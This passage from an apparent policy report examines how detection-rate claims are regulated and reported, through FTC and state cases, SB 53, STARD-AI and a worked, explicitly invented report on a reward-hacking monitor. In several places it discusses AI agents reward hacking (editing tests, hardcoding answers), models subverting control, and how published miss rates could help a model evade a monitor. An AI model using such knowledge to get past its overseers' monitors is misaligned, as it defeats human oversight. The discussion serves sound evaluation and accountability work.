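Workado must also keep any test or complaint that casts doubt on a claim, which makes it harder to run several tests and keep only the best one.

Workado had to email its subscribers about the settlement. It must report to the FTC after one year and then each year for three more years. The order lasts at least 20 years. The company paid nothing, but each future violation could cost it up to $53,088.

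Customers may never see the evidence behind a claim. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC's May 2025 summary for public comment, said the company would have to post a statement about its supporting evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order does not include this requirement, although one clause still refers to it by name. The FTC can demand the records, but a buyer who wants to check Workado's next accuracy figure has to ask the company for them.

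The order binds only Workado, and no court ruled on the allegations, but it shows how the FTC applies the law to a detection rate. A vendor that tested its monitor on short, prompted hacks and advertised it for long agent sessions would make much the same mistake.

### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had falsely advertised its scanners as detecting all weapons, ignoring harmless items and raising fewer false alarms than metal detectors. In October 2022, a school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. After the school raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%, double the earlier rate according to Gizmodo.

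That false-alarm figure must be the share of harmless people who set off the alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. Hardly anyone entering a school carries a weapon, so nearly all alarms would be false at any sensitivity setting.

The case is a clear example of a company claiming two benefits that trade off against each other. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the allegation that the scanners missed guns and knives at average settings and lost much of their advantage over metal detectors at higher settings.

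The FTC also challenged Evolv's claim that a "fully independent third party", a sports security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi, had tested its scanner. In its complaint, the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped to design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. NBC Chicago reported that Evolv released a 25-page version of the report but withheld a 52-page one, in which the scanner detected only 58% of knives. An outside tester's name on a report is therefore weak evidence unless the report discloses who designed the test and who could edit the results.

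A federal court approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires competent and reliable evidence for any claim about detection, false alarms or test results. Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days or had bought more of them over 45 days after starting to use them. The order gives no reason for these exceptions, but both cover schools that had a chance to see how the scanners performed.

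### IntelliVision's face recognition

IntelliVision sold face recognition software for home security systems. It claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had zero gender or racial bias, and was trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 different people, and that the company had used software to create variants of those images. According to Mondaq, the software ranked outside the top 100 for accuracy in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

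Counting variants of one face as separate faces is the same error as counting a hundred runs of one task as a hundred independent cases. The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires IntelliVision to record the number of images in each test, the number of different people in them, and any technique it used to modify the images. An equivalent report for an AI monitor would give the number of transcripts, the number of tasks behind them, and any rewriting of the transcripts.

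The IntelliVision order is stricter than Workado's in that it requires actual testing of the software, while Workado can rely on tests, studies or other expert evidence. IntelliVision must also document anything that contradicts the results. The FTC received no public comments on the order and made it final by a vote of 5–0.

### Pieces Technologies' hallucination rates

State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection laws. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a tool that summarises patients' records. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. The Texas Attorney General announced a settlement over the company's accuracy claims, which the office considered probably inaccurate (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind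 Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024).

By the rule of three, supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent summaries with no critical hallucinations, each checked by a method that rarely misses such errors. The public accounts of the settlement do not show what testing Pieces had done.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It told the HIPAA Journal that it believed its hallucination rate was accurate. The agreement lasts five years, although the attorney general can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

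The main remedy in Texas's settlement with Pieces was disclosure. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), when Pieces advertises a metric, it must either state what the metric means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. The first option gives buyers information that Workado's customers do not get. But disclosing the definition and method does not make a figure true, so buyers still need to know whether the method finds most of the errors.

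Pieces is the closest precedent for an AI developer that publishes its model's hacking rate, because it also involved a figure for how often an AI system goes wrong.

### Rules that may reach safety detectors

**US advertising law.** Section 5 of the FTC Act covers most for-profit companies, and it can apply when the customers are institutions, as in the FTC's case against Evolv, whose customers included schools. It clearly covers a vendor's detection-rate claim about a product it sells. A developer's claim about its own internal monitor is a harder case because the developer does not sell the monitor. The FTC would have to argue that the claim misled customers in a way that affected their choice of the developer's models. That argument is plausible if the claim appears in sales material, but less so if it appears only in a technical report.

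Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare the systems' accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe the accuracy that users can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. These articles would cover much of what detection-rate claims tend to omit.

The EU AI Act's performance requirements apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing or regulated products. The Act does not list general monitors for coding agents as high-risk. Such a monitor might qualify if it served as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, though the Act's preamble excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. For the same reasons, the requirements usually wouldn't cover a developer's internal monitor. Developers of the most capable general-purpose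 models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks, and can be fined for giving the EU's AI Office misleading information. That rule could cover a misleading detection rate in a document the office had requested.

Articles 13 and 15 were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so whether a provider already has to comply depends on that amendment.

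**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, is the law that most directly covers developers' claims about internal monitors. It bars developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that covers the risk of models circumventing oversight during internal use, and must not mislead the public about whether they follow it.

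The law would probably cover a claim by such a developer that its monitor catches 90% of sabotage attempts. It would probably cover a detection rate for cheating on programming exercises only if the developer used that rate to argue that catastrophic risk was low. The law does not apply to companies that only sell monitors.

SB 53 is also more lenient than the FTC's rule because it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It does not expressly require developers to have evidence before making a claim, but a developer without any would struggle to show that a precise figure was reasonable. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

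US securities law prohibits companies from misleading investors about facts that matter to their decisions. The prohibition covers private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones. It applies to statements about an internal monitor if investors would consider them important, which could include a claim that the monitor makes a costly incident unlikely.

The main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, requires proof that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, so it might not cover a detection rate that was wrong through mere carelessness. Liability is stricter for statements in the documents for a public share offering. Wording a claim as an opinion offers only partial protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in an offering document can mislead if it leaves out important facts about the company's basis for it. "We believe our monitor catches most misbehaviour"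 could therefore be misleading if nobody had measured how much misbehaviour the monitor missed.

In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with Presto Automation over the performance of its AI drive-through ordering system, which needed human help far more often than the company had indicated. The SEC was also investigating Evolv in 2024, according to StateScoop's *AI weapon-detection firm ‘deceptively’ advertised to schools, venues, says FTC*.

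**UK advertising rules.** The advertising industry's code resembles the US rule. Marketers must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them, and the code protects business readers as well as the public. It covers marketing on a company's own website but not press releases or editorial material. It therefore covers a detection rate on a vendor's product page aimed at British customers. It probably doesn't cover a detection rate in a developer's technical report on its internal monitor, but it would cover the same figure in an advertisement for the developer's model.

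The Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, can have an advertisement withdrawn but cannot impose fines. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. But most buyers of AI monitors are businesses, and separate regulations protect them.

### How strict the rule should be

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the FTC to strengthen its Workado order by prohibiting the company from making any marketing claim about its AI without independent testing (EPIC, 2025). It argued that ordinary buyers cannot test an AI product and have to rely on the seller's word. The FTC declined, replying that the evidence it already required could include independent tests.

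EPIC's examples of inflated claims also show why regulators would need to specify which measure independent testers report, since testers who reported the wrong one would not help buyers much. EPIC cites a gunshot detection system, advertised as 90% accurate, that had "34% confirmed false positives" over several months. If that is the share of alerts that were false, it does not directly contradict the accuracy figure. EPIC also treats the Epic sepsis model's AUROCs as percentages of correct predictions.

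Strict rules can also help honest sellers. A company that tests its monitor on difficult natural cases will usually advertise a lower detection rate than one that tests on easy planted cases. If sellers don't have to justify their rates, the company with the better evidence loses customers.

The opposing argument is that requiring too much proof suppresses useful information. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* recommends weighing the harms and benefits case by case. Its example is health advertising for breakfast cereals, where a mistaken claim would have done little harm and a correct one brought large benefits. By that test, early evidence might be enough for a claim about a monitor that only helps engineers choose which transcripts to read, but not for a claim that would lead customers to remove other safeguards.

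Some FTC commissioners have also worried about slowing a new technology. Melissa Holyoak warned in April 2025 against "misguided enforcement actions or excessive regulation", but in the same speech promised to stop companies from making unsubstantiated claims, according to Crowell & Moring.

Concern about innovation is a stronger argument against restricting products than against restricting claims. Workado can still sell its detector, and a small company can afford the testing needed for a narrow claim. If doctors had checked 5,000 of Pieces' summaries and found no critical hallucinations, the company could have said so. That result would have supported a rate below about 0.06%, which is much less impressive than 0.001% but requires one-sixtieth of the testing. A maker of AI monitors can also publish a result on 100 planted hacks, as long as it doesn't present the figure as a detection rate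 for real use.

### Whether the FTC has relaxed its position

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing tool. Inside Privacy describes this as the FTC's first action under the plan.

The Rytr order banned the company from offering a service for generating customer reviews, because users might publish fake ones. It did not concern a performance claim. The FTC concluded in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law. It noted that the tool had legitimate uses and that the complaint cited no published fake reviews. It also said it would continue to hold companies accountable if they deceive consumers about what their AI can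 do.

That reasoning does not apply to the orders against Workado, Evolv and IntelliVision, which concern the companies' own statements about their products. There is no sign that the FTC has reopened any of these orders. It finalised the Workado order a month after the Action Plan appeared, under the same chairman who later approved the Rytr decision. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over false claims about an AI-powered marketing service.

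Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports on a 2026 draft FTC policy statement, which warns companies that they risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government should not decide what is true, and urge the FTC to concentrate on protecting consumers. The draft concerns what models tell their users, so it would not change the evidence rule for advertised detection rates.

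## What a report of a detection rate should contain

The FTC's order against Workado lists the records that the company must keep about its tests, but customers may never see those records. In medicine, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) list what a study of a diagnostic test should publish. The first version, from 2003, had 25 items, and *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) expanded the list to 30.

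### STARD and STARD-AI

*Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy* (Korevaar, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the 2015 version was prepared. A small team reviewed 113 articles and reports, drew up 33 possible items, and then surveyed 85 researchers, editors and other specialists twice. A committee agreed on a draft at a two-day meeting in Amsterdam, and 32 people tried it out.

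Many of the items concern flaws that can inflate a test's measured accuracy. Researchers should state whether they recruited patients consecutively, at random or because they were easy to recruit, whether they chose the test's threshold in advance, and whether the people who decided who was ill knew the test result. They should also explain how they handled unclear and missing results. The items added in 2015 include the test's intended use, the study's hypotheses, the planned sample size and the sources of funding. Bossuyt and colleagues included hypotheses because researchers who have not stated one can more easily put a favourable spin on their results.

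An extended version for AI, STARD-AI, came out in September 2025. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, consulted more than 240 people and added or changed 18 items, and the list now has 40. Most of the additions concern data:

- where the data came from, and whether somebody collected them for the study, as part of routine work or from a public repository
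- who labelled them, and how experienced those people were
- how many cases the developers used for training, tuning, testing and external evaluation, and how the cases in each set differ
- whether the mix of cases matches the mix that users will meet

Quan and colleagues showed that a judge's AUROC rose to 0.997 when its training and test cases came from the same six datasets. A maker who reported these items could still publish that figure, but readers would see that no outside dataset supported it.

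STARD-AI also covers commercial interests, access to data and code, and whether the tool's outputs are stored for auditing.

### How much checklists help

More than 200 journals adopted the STARD reporting checklist, but evaluations found that studies reported an average of only 1.4 more of its items (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2). The checklist may not account for all of that gain, since other research practices changed over the same years. Korevaar and colleagues note that journals vary in how firmly they apply it.

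Reporting was still incomplete after *STARD 2015*. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of bedside ultrasound, which reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Researchers said they had followed STARD in only five of the studies. The raters agreed only moderately on which items a study had reported (kappa = 0.54), so a checklist score depends partly on judgement.

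Filling in a reporting checklist does not guarantee full disclosure. One research team attached the STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist to a preprint but left nine entries blank, including those for planned sample size, funding, commercial interests and access to data. Some of these may not have applied, but readers can at least see from the blanks what to ask about.

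Makers of AI monitors usually publish on their own websites, where no journal editor can send a report back for revision. A checklist will probably have even less effect there unless customers or auditors require it.

### Agreement is not accuracy

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical tests before they go on sale. Its nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the words "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, which is the best available method for establishing whether somebody has the condition. That method must not use the result of the test under evaluation.

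If no such standard exists, a company can compare its test with another imperfect one. The calculation is the same, but the FDA calls the results positive and negative percent agreement. Positive percent agreement is the share of the other test's positives that the new test also finds. The FDA's invented example, with 220 people, shows how far this can be from the truth:

| Comparison | Positives found | Negatives cleared |
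|---|---|---|
| With a reference standard | 44 of 51 (86.3%) | 168 of 169 (99.4%) |
| With an imperfect test | 40 of 44 (90.9%) | 171 of 176 (97.2%) |
| With the imperfect test, after rechecking disagreements | 45 of 46 (97.8%) | 174 of 174 (100%) |

The bottom row comes from a practice called discrepant resolution. The two tests disagreed about nine people, so the researchers checked those nine with the reference standard, which agreed with the new test on eight. They then corrected those eight labels and recalculated. The new test now appears almost perfect, although it misses about one in seven people with the condition.

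The recheck covered only the cases on which the tests disagreed, so it could raise their apparent agreement but never lower it. The FDA points out that even settling those cases by coin flip would raise it. Nobody rechecked the 211 people on whom the tests agreed, and both tests were wrong about seven of them. To estimate accuracy properly, the researchers would also have to check some of the 211.

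Testers of AI monitors can easily overstate a detection rate by checking only some of the labels. Suppose a language model labels the test cases, and people then review only those where the monitor disagrees with the label. The monitor's score rises whenever the reviewers side with it. Hacks that both the monitor and the labeling model missed are never reviewed, so they remain in the data as clean runs.

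Percent agreement also depends on prevalence. In the FDA's example, positive percent agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8% when the number of people without the condition quadruples, although neither test has changed. A maker who measures agreement on a test set with a high share of hacks can't expect the same figure on ordinary traffic.

Whether an AI monitor can have a reference standard depends on what it looks for. Kezendirane could replay an agent's actions and check whether the agent had removed orders from the list. Intent is much harder to establish. *Misalignment classifiers* argues that "intentionally misaligned" is not a crisp category, and that human labels are the best anyone can hope for. A maker can therefore make a stronger claim by defining the target as something the agent did, such as editing a test file. If the labels come from another model, the maker should report "90%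 positive agreement with GPT-5.4", not "90% sensitivity".

### Which details matter for an AI monitor

A report should begin with the tool's intended use, because that determines which cases belong in the test. The FDA recommends keeping results for populations outside the intended use separate and not calling them specificity. If a maker sells a monitor for long coding sessions, the report should put a low false positive rate on short chat conversations in a separate row or leave it out.

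The report should also name the exact version of the detector and its threshold. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a guard model, which screens a language model's conversations for problems, caught an average of 33.7% of misaligned cases at a false positive rate of 0.5%, and 44.1% at 2%. Combining it with checks for unusual text improved detection, but the best combination differed between false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. A buyer who saw results for only one false positive rate could choose the wrong tool for use at another.

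A report should describe how the test cases were produced in as much detail as it describes the detector. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute tested one monitor on successful synthetic attacks and varied only the "attack policy", meaning the way the attacks were generated. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of the attacks, depending on the policy. Its maker could therefore truthfully report a detection rate of 99.8% or 77%, and a reader who knew only that the cases were "synthetic attacks" could not tell how demanding the test had been.

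A test needs clean cases as much as bad ones. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested monitors that look for false steps in a model's reasoning, and it states that its sets containing only bad cases can be used to measure recall but not specificity. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) used 50 cases that called for an alert and 50 that did not on each benchmark. It reported detection and false alarm rates together, because a monitor that raises fewer alerts can have fewer false alarms but miss more bad cases. Its method raised detection in all nine comparisons and lowered false alarms in eight. Fifty clean cases are still few, because even with no false alarms on them, the false positive rate could be as high as about 6%.

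The counts should include cases without a verdict. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* compares conditions using only the transcripts on which a monitor gave valid verdicts in every condition. That is fair for comparing conditions but not for stating a detection rate. The FDA suggests calculating the results twice, once counting unclear verdicts as positive and once as negative. It also recommends giving each rate as both a fraction and a percentage, with a 95% confidence interval, and breaking results down by site and subgroup. For a monitor, the most useful breakdowns are by the source of the cases and the kind of misbehaviour.

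Finally, a report should give the expected prevalence of what the tool detects, so that users can estimate how many flags will be right. It should also disclose who paid for the test and who could change the results.

### Proposals for AI evaluations

No published standard for AI safety covers all of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological capabilities, is the closest in form. Its 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts, include the number of test items, the grading method, the agreement between human graders, the uncertainty of the results and an example question. Developers should also say in advance what result would prove their conclusion wrong, which few makers of monitors do. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a poor test can get a perfect score if it is fully documented.

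*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM criteria to three reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published before STREAM existed. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one report. None of the reports met the other seven, such as giving an example question.

Their comparison also shows how an unexplained change to a test can mislead readers. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which models had to pick one right answer. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

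For monitors of internal AI agents, GovAI recommends that developers report five things:

1. the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment
2. the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers
3. the share of those that the reviewers escalate
4. the delay between an attack and its detection
5. how closely the synthetic attacks resemble real ones

Strictly, the fifth recommendation is to make the attacks realistic, but readers can't judge that unless the developer describes them.

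Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, prefers to start from claims that outsiders can try to disprove. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, November 2026) proposes six such claims. Three of them are that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect a "rogue internal deployment" (a model running inside the company but outside the company's control), and that they can be trusted. Trust matters because developers often build monitors from their own models. The detection claim includes no number, so evaluators would have to decide what miss rate would disprove it. The proposal deliberately leaves out sandboxes and blocking, and covers only whether somebody would notice an incident and disclose it properly.

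The report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists open problems in six categories of monitoring, based on three workshops and a literature review. It is a guide for researchers and does not prescribe what a developer should publish.

The three most detailed lists overlap surprisingly little:

| Information | STARD-AI | GovAI | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
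| Number of test cases | Yes | No | Yes |
| How test cases got their labels or grades | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uncertainty of the results | Yes | No | Yes |
| False positives | Yes | No | No |
| Funding | Yes | No | No |
| Share of traffic monitored | No | Yes | No |
| Share of synthetic attacks that reviewers escalate | No | Yes | No |
| Delay before detection | No | Yes | No |

STREAM, GovAI's recommendations and STARD-AI all cover, at least in part, where the test cases come from. STREAM has no row for false positives because it covers capability tests, which raise no alarms. GovAI's omission of false positives is more serious, because a developer could satisfy all five recommendations with a monitor that sends every transcript to reviewers, as long as the reviewers could cope. STARD-AI was written for a single test and doesn't cover traffic that the test is never run on.

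Adapting STARD-AI and adding GovAI's items on coverage, review and delay would therefore be better than writing a new standard, since medicine already has too many. A review summarised in *AI in Healthcare* found 26 reporting guidelines for medical AI, 12 of them for specific fields, but none that was both universal and of high quality. Bossuyt and colleagues say that most STARD items are useful for tests that monitor patients over time, and welcome extensions.

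### A filled-in report

This report describes an invented language model judge called Monitor M. It fits on about a page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Choosing which training runs of coding agents people should review. Not for blocking actions or for use as a training signal. |
| Detector | Version 3.2, with fixed instructions. Reads the whole transcript, including written reasoning. Threshold 0.80, chosen in April 2026 on 500 older runs of other tasks. |
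| Behaviour | Any attempt to pass a task's tests without solving the task, whether or not it works. |
| Cases | One customer's agents made 38,000 runs in May 2026, four on each of 9,500 tasks. The tester drew 2,000 tasks at random and one run of each. |
| Sample size | Fixed in advance to yield about 100 bad runs and an interval of about ±8 points for sensitivity. |
| Labels | Two engineers read each transcript, the final files and the hidden test results, without seeing the monitor's output or each other's labels. They agreed on 1,880 runs (70 bad, 1,810 clean). A third, also blind, judged 30 of the rest bad, 50 clean and 40 unclear. |
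| Sensitivity | 78 of 100 (78%, 95% interval 69–85%) |
| False positive rate | 19 of 1,860 (1.0%, 95% interval 0.7–1.6%) |
| By behaviour | Hardcoded answers: 46 of 50. Edited tests or scoring scripts: 26 of 30. Invented output data: 6 of 20. |
| Planted cases | Flagged 188 of 200 hacks that testers inserted into other transcripts (94%, 95% interval 90–97%). Not included in the figures above. |
| No verdict | 22 runs were too long for the monitor and count as unflagged. If people reviewed them all, sensitivity would be 82% and the false positive rate 2.0%. |
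| Unclear labels | 40 runs, excluded from both rates. Counting them all as bad lowers sensitivity to 66%. Counting them all as clean raises the false positive rate to 1.8%. |
| Prevalence | 5.1% in this sample, where 80% of flags were right. At 0.5%, about 28% would be right if the error rates stayed the same. |
| Independence | The maker paid an outside laboratory, which drew the sample, hired the engineers and kept the labels. The maker could not change or withhold the results. |
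| Limits | One customer, coding tasks only, and agents that had not trained against the monitor. Test again after any change to the agents or the monitor. |

The full counts are:

| | Bad | Clean | Unclear label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 78 | 19 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 1,823 | 25 |
| No verdict | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 1,860 | 40 |

A less careful maker could have reported a higher sensitivity from the same data. Pooling the natural and planted cases would give 89%. Dropping every run on which the first two engineers disagreed would also raise the figure if the monitor did worse on those runs. For example, if it caught 63 of the 70 bad runs they agreed on and 15 of the other 30, dropping those 30 would raise its sensitivity from 78% to 90%.

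The breakdown by behaviour matters most to customers whose agents work with data. The monitor caught only 30% of the runs with invented output, and with 20 cases the true rate could be from about 15% to 52%. For these customers, the overall figure of 78% is far too high an estimate.

Monitor M is a simple case because it reads every run. A developer reporting on a live system would also have to give the figures GovAI recommends on coverage, delay, and how many synthetic attacks reach reviewers and are escalated.

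### Matching the headline to the evidence

A headline can't include all of this. The maker of Monitor M might consider three versions:

1. "Detects 94% of reward hacking."
2. "Detects 78% of reward hacking by coding agents, with a 1% false positive rate."
3. "Version 3.2 flagged 78 of 100 reward hacks and 1% of clean runs in a random sample of one customer's coding runs from May 2026."

The evidence does not support the 94% claim. That figure comes from planted cases, and the monitor did much worse on the natural ones. The claim also leaves out false alarms and covers every kind of AI system, although the laboratory tested only coding agents.

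The claim "Detects 78%" uses the figure from the right test and includes both error rates. But it covers coding agents in general, and the evidence comes from one customer's agents in one month. A customer whose agents invent more output and hardcode fewer answers would see a lower rate. To support the general claim, the maker would need similar results from several customers with different agents and tasks.

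The claim that begins "Version 3.2 flagged" is fully supported because it only reports what happened in the test, whereas "detects" would make it a claim about future performance. The counts let readers calculate the uncertainty. A link to the full report should follow the claim, since a buyer could still overlook the weak result on invented output.

A maker who has run only the planted test could write that the tool "flagged 188 of 200 reward hacks that testers inserted into coding transcripts", and add that the test did not measure false alarms. This wording is less persuasive than "detects 94%", but it is accurate.

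### Keeping tests secret

Some developers may object to full disclosure. If the transcripts appear online, future models may train on them, and a detector could then score well by recognising them. Details of what a monitor misses could also help an attacker, or a model that has read the report, get past it.

Most of the entries for Monitor M carry little risk of this kind, because sample sizes, counts, intervals and funding sources don't reveal any transcript. Reed and colleagues argue that the owner of a private benchmark can publish one example question and keep many of the benefits of secrecy.

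The breakdown by behaviour is a harder case because it shows that the monitor usually misses invented output. Customers need to know this, but it would also help anyone trying to evade the monitor. One compromise is to give customers the breakdown in confidence and publish the rate for the weakest category without naming it. Publishing "30% in the weakest of three categories" would warn the public not to rely on the overall figure while revealing little about how to evade the monitor.

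Outside auditors can check evidence that a developer doesn't publish. Under STREAM, a developer can omit sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) goes further, recommending that assessors get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, under stronger security controls. The assessments would first cover three areas, including internal monitoring, and assessors would publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that such evaluators verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish their findings.

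Developers have started to allow this. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the four projects, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether models try to subvert control during internal use and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because readers of a confidential audit cannot otherwise learn what the auditors were unable to examine.

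Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The pilot shows that confidential access is possible at a leading developer, but it is too early to say whether it will produce trustworthy detection rates.

An auditor's statement, like a test report, should include what the auditor saw, who paid, and who could edit or block publication. For instance, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report, and readers know this only because METR disclosed it.

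### The cost for small companies

Good evidence takes a lot of labor to produce. If each engineer needed 15 minutes per transcript, two readings of Monitor M's 2,000 runs would take 1,000 hours. Large developers can more easily spare the staff, and they have plenty of natural transcripts to sample. A strict standard could therefore keep small companies out of the market, even if their tools are better.

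Reporting takes little work compared with testing. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. The FDA also says it looks for the "least burdensome" approach. Most entries in Monitor M's report record decisions that any tester has to make anyway, such as the threshold and the definition of a hack.

The amount of testing needed can depend on the claim. A small company could plant 100 hacks and have two engineers check 300 ordinary runs, which would take about 150 hours. If its monitor flagged 91 of the hacks and three of the clean runs, the company could publish those counts. The 95% interval for the false positive rate would run from about 0.3% to 2.9%, which would be enough to show that the monitor does not flag everything.

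To measure how many natural hacks the monitor catches, the company could ask a customer for permission to test it on a random sample of the customer's runs. The customer would then learn how well the monitor works on its own agents, which it can't learn from results on another company's traffic. They could also share the work and cost of labelling.

A claim that leads customers to remove other safeguards needs the same evidence from a small company as from a large one, because missed sabotage does the same damage in either case. A small company without that evidence can still sell its monitor as an addition to human review.
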